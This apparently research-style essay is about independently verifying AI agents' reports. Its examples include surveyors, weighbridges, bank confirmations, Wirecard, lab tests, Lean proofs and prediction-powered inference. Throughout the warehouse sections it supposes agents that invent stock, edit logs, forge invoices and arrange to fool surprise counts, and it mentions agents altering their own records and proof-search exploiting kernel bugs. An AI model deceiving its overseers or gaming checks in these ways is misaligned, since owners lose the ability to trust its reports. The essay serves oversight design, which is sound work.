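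The surveyor also needs access to evidence that the company's agents didn't select. The agents' files are not enough, so the surveyor needs to walk through the warehouse and choose which crates to open.

The owners should know roughly how many errors the expert misses. To estimate this, they can plant errors, as the peer-review researchers did, in claims like those in the real check and allow the same amount of time.

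For important claims, the owners could have the expert work on site without a chatbot and explain the verdict in person. Using AI to tidy the wording afterwards does no harm if the verdict stays the same. If the expert relied on a model to decide whether the report was true, the owners should treat the verdict as another AI verifier's.

Owners have the final say on questions of value, such as whether to accept a cheaper motor with a higher risk of failure. But they can only decide properly if somebody has reliably established how high the risk is.

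## When can physical measurements and third-party records serve as the outside check?

A scale isn't trained on web pages, so outdated pages can't skew its reading the way they can skew a language model's answers. But a measurement usually passes through files, messages and software before anyone acts on it. To decide whether it counts as an anchor, the owners of the pump company can trace the path from the fact to the reading they receive and check at each step whether the reporter or any trained model could alter the result.

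### The path test in a warehouse

Suppose the agents report 4,000 pumps but have invented 500 of them. The owners could consult four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Path to the owners | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera images | Pumps → camera → image files → model that counts → owners | A trained model produces the count |
| Weighbridge log | Lorry → scale → log file → agents → owners | The agents can edit the log |
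| Supplier's invoice | Supplier's records → invoice → agents → owners | The agents can alter or invent the invoice |
| Surprise count | Pumps → surveyor → owners | The surveyor can make a mistake or take a bribe |

Only the surprise count works as an outside check without changes. A person, rather than a model, could count the pumps in the images, but the agents might supply last month's pictures. The owners could prevent that with a camera that sends images straight to them. Even then, the images wouldn't show whether a sealed crate is full.

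The weighbridge weighs each lorry before and after it unloads. If a pump weighs 20 kg and all the stock arrived this quarter, the deliveries should total 80 tonnes. If 500 pumps were missing, they would total only 70 tonnes, a gap far too large to be a weighing error. But agents who can edit the log can add the other 10 tonnes, and agents in the Hugging Face incident altered their own records. The owners should therefore get the weights directly from whoever runs the weighbridge. Weight also doesn't identify the goods, since 10 tonnes of scrap iron would weigh the same as the missing pumps.

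The supplier is outside the company, but the owners received its invoice through the agents. The owners could contact the supplier themselves, using an address they found independently. The supplier's answer would show how many pumps the company bought, but not how many are still in the warehouse.

Agents that run the company's email and calendar could learn the date of a surprise count and borrow pumps from another warehouse beforehand. The owners should therefore arrange the visit without using those systems, and the surveyor should send the result straight to the owners. The count still wouldn't show who owns the pumps.

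### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when countries report how much nuclear material they hold. It must verify that these reports are both correct and complete, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors read the operators' records but don't rely on them alone. IAEA training slides also list item counting, independent measurements and unannounced inspections.

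Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, radiation monitors and seals that reveal tampering, according to Georgia Tech. Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* describes how inspectors check the cameras, examine the seals for tampering and attach new seals to the most recent containers.

A seal can show that someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from opening it. The pump company's surveyor could seal each crate after counting its contents. Next quarter, the surveyor could check the seals and recount only the crates whose seals are new or broken.

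Completeness is harder to verify than correctness, because counting the declared stock can't reveal undeclared stock in a second warehouse. The IAEA's methods include environmental sampling (US Department of Energy, 2021), which can detect traces of undeclared material. The owners would have similar difficulty finding debts that the agents left out of the accounts.

### Letters to the bank

Financial auditors check a company's cash by asking the bank that holds it. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for this in *AS 2310* (2023). The standard applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

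When a third party holds a company's cash, auditors must either get confirmation from that party or look directly at its records, for example on the bank's secure website. A PCAOB summary describes this as a new requirement. The auditor has to choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies directly. A reply from an unexpected address is a warning sign. If a bank sends its reply to anyone else, the auditor must ask it to send another directly to the auditor, and must treat the bank as not having replied if none arrives.

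Auditors may use an electronic service to carry the messages, but only if the company can't override the service's protections against interception and alteration. This condition is close to the path test, and for the pump company it would rule out a service that the agents administer.

The standard also notes that a blank form, which asks the bank to fill in the balance, may provide more reliable evidence than one that already states the balance. However, fewer recipients may reply to a blank form. Similarly, the owners should ask the pump supplier how many pumps it delivered, rather than whether it delivered 4,000.

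The rules are looser for money that customers owe. If direct confirmation isn't feasible, auditors may use documents the company received from outsiders, such as shipping documents and signed contracts. The standard calls this obtaining external information "indirectly". The supplier's invoice in the agents' files is this weaker kind of evidence.

Auditors haven't always followed the earlier rules. The PCAOB rewrote the standard after repeated inspection findings and enforcement actions against auditors, including for failing to keep control of the confirmation process (Federal Register, 2023).

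### Wirecard

Outside confirmations can be false, as they were for the German payments company Wirecard. It became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in escrow accounts in Asia did not exist.

The accounting firm KPMG had investigated Wirecard shortly before. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes about €1 billion of payments into escrow accounts between 2016 and 2018. The only evidence for them was balance confirmations from the trustee who managed the accounts. KPMG received no bank statements for these payments. It verified another €85 million of payments from bank statements, but the statements came from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned.

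KPMG received bank confirmations for the end of 2019 that were addressed to Wirecard's regular auditor, EY. KPMG wanted confirmations sent directly by neutral offices within the banks, but the pandemic delayed these. It therefore reported in April 2020 that it could not yet judge whether the confirmations it had received were reliable.

In June, the banks told EY that they couldn't match the account numbers to any account. Philstar (2020) reports that both Philippine banks denied that Wirecard was a client, and that the company acknowledged "spurious balance confirmations". Fortune (2020) reports that a bank in Singapore, which had supposedly held the money earlier, said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

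Some of the false evidence came from inside Wirecard. The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) cites people familiar with the case who said the former head of accounting had admitted forging documents KPMG requested. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

More than 200 million transaction records from the company didn't expose the problem either. KPMG received these records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had found no sign that they differed materially from the accounts, or any reason for significant doubt about their authenticity. The transactions belonged to a business that Wirecard supposedly ran through partner companies in Asia and Dubai. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that a judge in Munich said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that this business existed. The former chief executive, Markus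 Braun, maintains that it was real, and a verdict is expected on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

AI verifiers from five developers would probably have done no better with those 200 million records, because consistent records can still be false. Asking the banks directly was much more useful. A bribed employee could still send a false confirmation from the bank's real address, but that is harder if the reply comes from a neutral office.

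### Laboratory tests of AI-produced claims

Scientists have begun to test AI systems' claims and designs in the laboratory, with mixed results. A well-known case is A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab team initially announced 41 new compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days, and that an outside critique concluded none of them was new.

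A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning tools helped interpret the patterns. Critics doubted the automated analysis and objected that it neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. When disorder is neglected, a known disordered compound can look like a new, ordered one.

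The team responded to these concerns in 2026 with its own reanalysis (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction upheld 36 of the robots' 40 reported successes in making compounds and left four inconclusive. It also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that had predicted the compounds, so the broader claim of novelty did not hold up.

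X-rays can show what is in a powder, but finding out whether anyone has made the material before requires searching earlier records. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses A-Lab to make a similar point, that real experimental evidence still has to be classified and compared with existing databases.

Other AI-predicted materials have had the same problem. Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which researchers then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound wasn't new. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) includes X-ray data for eleven samples that researchers made from a model's proposals. The data for at least five of them fitted simple disordered alloys better than the ordered compounds the model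 had predicted.

Laboratory tests sometimes produce no result. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that 24 samples were prepared of compounds chosen with the help of AI, but eight stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed.

In a cleaner test, Anthropic had its Claude models design small proteins to bind particular targets, and outside laboratories made and tested them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets. The researchers excluded a sixteenth target because its measurements were inconclusive.

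The laboratory measurements were fairly well protected against bias and error. Adaptyv, one of the laboratories, received the designs without knowing which model had made them, and measured each one in duplicate. About 73% of the designs failed even though Claude had selected them as likely to bind, which shows why a model's prediction can't replace the measurement. The success rate of about 27% was still good, since Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%.

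Re-analysing existing data is a weaker check than a new experiment. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audited three hypotheses about radiation biology from an AI system called Kosmos. It compared each proposed gene or gene set with thousands chosen at random from the same data. One hypothesis was partly supported, because one of its two genes predicted the response to radiation better than 99.6% of random genes. The result for another was ambiguous.

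The third hypothesis failed because about 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but with only four cell lines, "unsupported" would be safer. They used the same public data as Kosmos, so their audit could expose a poor analysis but not an error in the original measurements.

New experiments are hard to scale up. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. AI may not remove this bottleneck soon. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026).

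### What more sensors can and can't fix

Additional sensors can make tampering harder, but only if their readings reach the owners by different paths. If ten cameras are connected to a computer that the agents control, the agents could tamper with the footage from all of them there, and an eleventh camera would add little. By contrast, to hide 500 missing pumps from the weighbridge operator, the supplier and a surveyor, the agents would have to deceive or corrupt each of them.

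More sensors can also help when one measurement covers too little. A weighbridge measures weight, opening a crate shows what the goods are, and a test run shows whether a pump works. However, each additional property needs its own instrument. Adaptyv's tests showed that proteins bound to their targets, but not that they would work in living cells or be safe for patients.

A sensor installed now cannot show whether the agents ran last month's safety test on the motor. The owners could pay a laboratory to repeat the test on a motor picked at random from the stock. A pass would show that this motor is safe under the test conditions, but not that the agents ran the original test.

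Measurements and records can't settle some claims. If the agents forecast that sales will double, the owners can check current sales, but they can't yet measure next year's. A log can show that an agent deleted a file without showing why. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, so a single outcome is weak evidence of its quality. More sensors would provide better evidence about these claims, but people would still have to judge them.

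Adding sensors can make a check more dependent on trained models, because the more data the sensors produce, the more tempting it is to have a model interpret it. Models can do this well. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a chemical sample, and it calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. But when it compared two other measurements of the sample, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared, although only two had. It caught this mistake itself, and the laboratory's analysis provided a separate check.

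The owners should keep the raw readings and have a person or a fixed program interpret the most important ones. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for 240 attempts to make materials. Conventional software fitted the X-ray patterns, and a diffraction specialist then validated every result, which included checking it against alternative explanations of the pattern. The owners don't need a specialist for the weighbridge, because they can read the weight on the ticket themselves.

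## When can proof checkers, tests and other fixed programs serve as the outside check?

A program that adds up the pump company's ledger follows rules a programmer wrote, and it gives the same result every time it checks the same ledger. If the result is wrong, someone can find the faulty rule and correct it. When an AI verifier passes a false report, there is no such rule to find, and the verifier's answer may change if the prompt is reworded or the model is updated.

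A fixed program can serve as the outside check even if an AI model wrote it, because the model takes no part in the verdict. But if the model has a tax rate wrong, for example, it may write that rate into the program, which will then apply it every time.

### How the Lean proof checker works

Among the strictest fixed programs are proof checkers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used one called Lean for their recent mathematical results. This is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

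```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := And.intro h.2 h.1
```

Everything before the `:=` is the *formal statement* that, for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The letter h names the assumption that "P and Q" is true. Everything after the `:=` is the *proof term*, which builds the conclusion from that assumption. It joins the second half of h, which proves Q, and the first half, which proves P, in that order.

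Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as an object of that type. Lean's *kernel* works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. If the proof had been `h.1 h.2` instead, it would have proved "P and Q", and the kernel would have rejected it.

Long proofs work the same way, except that helper programs or AI models usually write the proof term. Nobody has to trust them, because the kernel checks the finished term. The kernel is much smaller than the rest of Lean, and other people can write their own version of it. Lean's public list of checkers includes one that has accepted all 54,475 exported theorems and definitions in a core part of Lean. If it meets something it doesn't support, it gives no verdict.

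### AI-produced proofs in autumn 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced algorithm that refutes this, with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, also with a Lean proof, that an internal Claude model discovered. The paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

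Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof, but he wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Two researchers had already posted simpler proofs, so Lean wasn't the only reason for confidence.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, also came with a Lean proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, reports that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the 166-page paper in Lean. According to a 2005 estimate, a person needed about 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would have taken a person 132,800 hours. The comparison isn't exact,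 because many AI agents can work at once, but formal proofs have clearly become far quicker to produce.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the proof as enormous and "Lean-only", so mathematicians have to extract its strategy from the code.

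If a theorem has a Lean proof, it matters little whether AI models from different developers make the same mistakes. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

### Gaps between the formal proof and the claim

Bill Gasarch writes in the Computational Complexity blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that the issue is possible mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean, not bugs in Lean itself. After such a mistake, Lean would verify a different theorem from the intended one.

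Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's result. It correctly states that 3-SAT has a faster algorithm than the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) allows, but with a weaker speed guarantee than OpenAI's paper gives. Szeider also found that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorem is true, but it doesn't mean that computers can now solve 3-SAT faster in practice.

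A formal proof may also leave out a difficult step. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalised an AI-generated paper that refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its system proved in Lean that the refutation follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but it did not prove that theorem, so readers still had to accept it on other grounds.

Even if the statement is right, a Lean proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a proof that wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that proof in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original was sound.

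Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five. They say the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's argument, but they don't claim the argument is wrong. They also show that no computer program can translate faithfully in every case, though this doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

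The same thing could happen with a business report. If the company's agents gave a correct profit figure but explained it badly, a program that recalculated the profit would approve the figure without testing the explanation.

Reading the formal statements is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists the Lean version of each main result, so a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. But the release's review status is "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents read the statements, the part of the review that most needs a human expert.

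### Added axioms and kernel bugs

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, but authors can add more, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The security company wrote a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in Lean's software. The proof's list contained a fourth entry, which lets Lean trust the result of a compiled program. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days, but even before then, anyone who read the list would have had reason to be suspicious.

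Calling a proof "machine-verified" is not enough without the formal statement and the list of axioms. For example, it is an open question whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve (P = NP). Mintpath published a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP and disclosed that it rests on two added axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

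The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, which was false. The kernel had failed to check certain parameters that a definition takes but never uses, and this let a malformed expression through.

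Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days after Kumar's publication. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They have since turned the bug into a public test, "nested-unused-param", for other checkers. The list of axioms could not have exposed this bug, because the bug allowed someone to prove a contradiction without adding an axiom.

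Nanoda did not have the same bug. It had an unrelated one, however, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both (Lean release notes, 2026). Two checkers with different bugs would rarely accept the same accidental error, but someone who knows both bugs can write an invalid proof that both accept.

An honest proof is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug, but an AI system that tries millions of ways to get a proof accepted might find one. AI can already help find such bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug that month, according to the notes for an earlier Lean release (2026). That bug did not affect the method Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. For an important proof, it makes sense to use that method with an up-to-date kernel and several independent checkers.

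### Tests, reconciliations and look-ups

Most fixed programs establish much less than a Lean proof does:

| Fixed program | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type checker for code | The code doesn't mix up kinds of data, such as text and numbers | It adds tax where it should subtract it |
| Test suite | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | It fails on other inputs |
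| Reconciliation of accounts | The figures in two files agree | The same agents invented both sets of figures |
| Citation look-up | The cited document exists | The document doesn't support the claim |

Test suites often pass faulty code. Many of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and in its repeat with AI agents, failed later despite passing 200 tests. A program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests.

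Tests that a model writes may have the same blind spots as the model's code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) cites a study in which model-written tests concentrated on the kinds of errors that models make and neglected the more varied errors of human programmers.

Proving a program correct is stronger than testing it, but it still covers only what someone specified. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven shared in 2026, describes two bugs in a program that had a Lean proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had specified that the program should resist such an attack. The other was in the software that Lean programs need to run.

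Rules for spotting bad sources can miss a lot too. In a small simulation, a program deducted points from citations for features such as old age, a suspicious web domain or conspiracy-theory language. It rejected none of the genuine citations, but it missed 33 of the 52 fabricated ones (63%). Most of those it missed had not lost enough points to be rejected, so the researcher could see which rules to add.

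The fabricated citations were artificial, so the miss rate could be quite different in practice. But a check with a 63% miss rate would add less to verifier A than the similar verifier B does, even if its misses were uncorrelated with A's. The program would still be worth running, because it takes few resources and raised no false alarms in the simulation.

The value of a reconciliation also depends on how the records were delivered. A match between the ledger and a bank statement is good evidence about the cash only if the bank sent the statement directly to the owners.

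### Is AI review circular without a specification?

Zietsman argues that when one AI model reviews another's code without an outside description of what the code should do, the review is circular, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, but it still lacks that description. Zietsman's remedy is an *executable specification*, a set of examples with required results that a program can run against the code.

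Zietsman tested this argument in three small experiments. Each used five pieces of code with one planted bug apiece. The first used textbook bugs, and Claude found all five in every run without a specification. The second used violations of professional conventions. Claude always found three of them, found a fourth in four of five runs and never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates.

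The third experiment used four AI reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic's models. In one piece of code, someone had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five runs, and the other three reviewers never did. Claude labeled the swapped figures correct each time. All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run.

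The executable specifications caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because their author knew which bugs to look for. The experiments therefore show that a specification helps if it contains the relevant rule, but not how often real specifications contain it.

I think "circular" is too strong for rules that a reviewer may have learned in training. Gemini knew the fuel rule without seeing a specification. The argument is much stronger for rules that nobody has published. If the pump company's owners have decided that pumps on loan to customers don't count as stock, no model could have learned this from the web.

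Having a rule to check against may also matter more than whether a program can do the checking. In a first attempt at the second experiment, descriptions in the code stated the conventions. Claude checked the code against these statements, so Zietsman had to remove them. However, Zietsman also cites evidence that models are unreliable at judging whether code meets written requirements, which is a reason to use a fixed program where possible.

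The remedy is weaker if a model also writes the specification. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model wrote test scenarios in under five minutes, and staff reported often saving a full day of work per feature. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build software from scratch, AI reviewers inspect each task and an AI agent then revises the specification or the tests.

If the company's agents wrongly believe that the yearly write-off on machinery is still 25%, they could write accounting software that uses 25% and a test that requires it, and the software would pass every time. Zietsman recognises that a fixed program can't detect a wrong specification, and relies on people to confirm that the scenarios describe what they want. But people who approve a model's draft tend to trust it too readily, which is known as automation bias. The owners would do better to write the most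 important requirements themselves before seeing the agents' version, and to take the tax rate from the tax authority's own table.

### Which claims can a program check?

A program can check a claim if someone can state in advance exactly what would make it true and the program can get the necessary data. Programs can check sums, mathematical proofs and the output of code on given inputs. They can also check whether a quotation appears in the cited document, but judging whether the quotation supports the agents' conclusion usually takes a person or a model.

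Some properties of software, such as how it behaves when the network fails, show up only when it runs. A checking program can monitor these but often can't verify them beforehand. Other properties depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. Zietsman considers AI reviewers useful for these because they can point out code that seems to depart from the intended design.

The owners can sometimes make a vague claim checkable by narrowing it. "The motor is safe" could become "the motor stayed below 80°C for 24 hours at full load". A program can compare that with a temperature log, provided the log came directly from the laboratory. The program can't determine whether 80°C is a safe limit or whether 24 hours is long enough, so an engineer would have to decide both before the test.

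## How many outside checks are needed, and on which reports?

The owners of the pump company can't send a surveyor after every claim, so they might hope to learn from the verifiers' votes how many false reports are getting through. The votes alone don't contain this information. Suppose two companies, P and Q, each have three AI verifiers judge 10,000 reports, and the votes turn out to be identical:

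| Verifiers that flag the report | Reports | False reports at P | False reports at Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 729 | 729 | 729 |
| Two | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| One | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| None | 9,001 | 1 | 501 |

P has 1,000 false reports, and each of its verifiers independently misses 10% of them. Q has 1,000 such reports plus 500 that rest on forged bank statements, which none of its verifiers recognises as forged. Each of Q's verifiers therefore misses 100 of the first 1,000 and all of the other 500, which is 600 of 1,500, or 40%.

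Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Two different situations produce the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which one is real. Any score calculated from the votes has the same weakness. For example, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) measures disagreement among AI judges with vote entropy, which is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

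### Estimating error rates without known answers

Statisticians can estimate error rates without knowing any of the right answers, but only by making assumptions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, which may contain observers' mistakes. Applied to AI verifiers, it can start from the majority verdict on each report and then alternate between two steps:

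1. Treat the current guesses about which reports are false as correct, and calculate how often each verifier misses false reports and flags true ones.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each report is false, which gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose verifiers A and B pass a report and C flags it. In the second step, the weight in favour of the report being false is

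π × m_A × m_B × (1 − m_C)

where π is the estimated share of false reports and each m is a verifier's miss rate. A similar product gives the weight in favour of its being true, and comparing the two gives the probability. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the verifiers' errors are statistically independent.

For both P and Q, the method would estimate that 10% of reports are false and that each verifier misses 10% of the false ones. These estimates are correct for P but badly wrong for Q. Checking the model's fit to the data would not reveal the error, because the fit is perfect. Three verifiers can vote in eight patterns, which gives seven free proportions, and the model has seven unknowns it can adjust to match them.

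The method can also undervalue an outside check. If two similar AI verifiers approve a report listing stock that doesn't exist and a surveyor flags it, the calculation may count the verifiers as accurate and the surveyor's flag as a false alarm.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent. There are six unknowns: two miss rates, two false-alarm rates and two rates of disease. Each population supplies three free proportions, so the two together supply six, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns.

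They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match supports the method in this case, but showing it required the cultures, which don't depend on either skin test.

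Both methods also have a second solution that fits the votes equally well, with true and false swapped. Hui and Walter rule it out using prior knowledge that the standard test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* instead uses agreement with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. An AI verifier and a surveyor are closer to meeting this condition than two language models are. The owners could compare the verifier's and surveyor's verdicts on two warehouses with different amounts of fraud, although the miss rates might differ between warehouses if one had cleverer fraud.

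*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests are not independent: they may measure the same biomarker, or they may all work less well on mild cases. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

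Some statistical models allow for dependence between tests, but *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones as difficult to implement. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, which covers tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, researchers with ten or fewer tests can rarely tell from the results which of these models assumes the right form of dependence. One alternative is a partial gold standard, in which researchers establish the true diagnosis for some of the patients.

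### Correcting a panel with a few outside checks

A small number of outside checks would distinguish P from Q. If a surveyor or a bank checked 100 random reports from the 9,001 that every verifier passed, they would find, on average, five or six false ones at Q and almost none at P. The chance of finding none at Q is about 0.3%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. For the owners, the calculation is

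estimated share of false reports = share the panel flags + average correction on the checked reports

The correction for a checked report is +1 if the report is false and the panel passed it, −1 if the report is true and the panel flagged it, and 0 if the panel was right.

Suppose the panel flags 2% of 100,000 reports. The owners check 500 reports at random and find 10 false ones that the panel passed and no false alarms. The average correction is 10/500, or 2 percentage points, so the estimate rises from 2% to 4%. The 95% margin of error is

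1.96 × √(V_c/n + V_p/N)

V_c is the variance of the corrections, V_p is the variance of the panel's verdicts, n is the number of checks and N is the number of reports. Both variances here are 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. With 500 checks and 100,000 reports, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%.

Without the panel, the same 500 checks would have found about 20 false reports. That also gives an estimate of 4%, but with a margin of 1.7 points. The owners would need about 975 checks to match the precision of 500 checks plus the panel.

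This calculation doesn't require the verifiers' errors to be independent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid. In the original method, poor predictions could make the estimate less precise than one based on the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) largely fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less useful.

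The sample has to be random, and it can't have been used to train or adjust the panel. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a sample that wouldn't work. A human author labelled 500 translated passages and found errors in 190, or 38%. But the set deliberately included many cases useful for diagnosis, so 38% is not an estimate of the translations' overall error rate.

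The outside checks also have to be accurate. If the surveyor found 10 false reports but misses 30% of them, the reports checked probably included about 14, and the estimate should be closer to 4.9% than 4%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs. The pump company would need about 3,100 checks for a margin of half a percentage point. Halving the margin generally takes about four times as many.

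### How much checking can an AI verifier save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. They considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of trusted labels and any number of AI verdicts. The verdicts can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the truth, rather than between two verifiers' misses. In the example above, r² is about 0.49, so each outside check combined with the AI's verdicts is worth nearly two outside checks alone.

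If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are errors to find. Suppose a reporter's claims are true 900 times out of 1,000, and the judge is also right 900 times:

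| The judge's 100 mistakes | Value of each trusted label |
| --- | --- |
| Flags 100 true claims and catches every false one | 1.8 |
| Misses 50 false claims and flags 50 true ones | 1.25 |
| Passes everything | 1 |

The judge is 90% accurate in every row, but its verdicts are useless in the last row. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a verifier will save.

The limit applies no matter who developed the judge. To save more than half of the outside checks, a rival's model has to be more accurate than the reporter, not just different from it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the reporter could in principle save up to three-quarters of them. Larger savings are also possible when checking a claim is much easier than producing it, such as when a program or model only has to add up a ledger.

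In practice the savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. When the judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little.

Those models are now old, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones reduced the need for human labels even less. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers, making 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. Only six pairs on the text benchmark needed fewer human labels when the AI judge was used, and none did on the benchmark with images.

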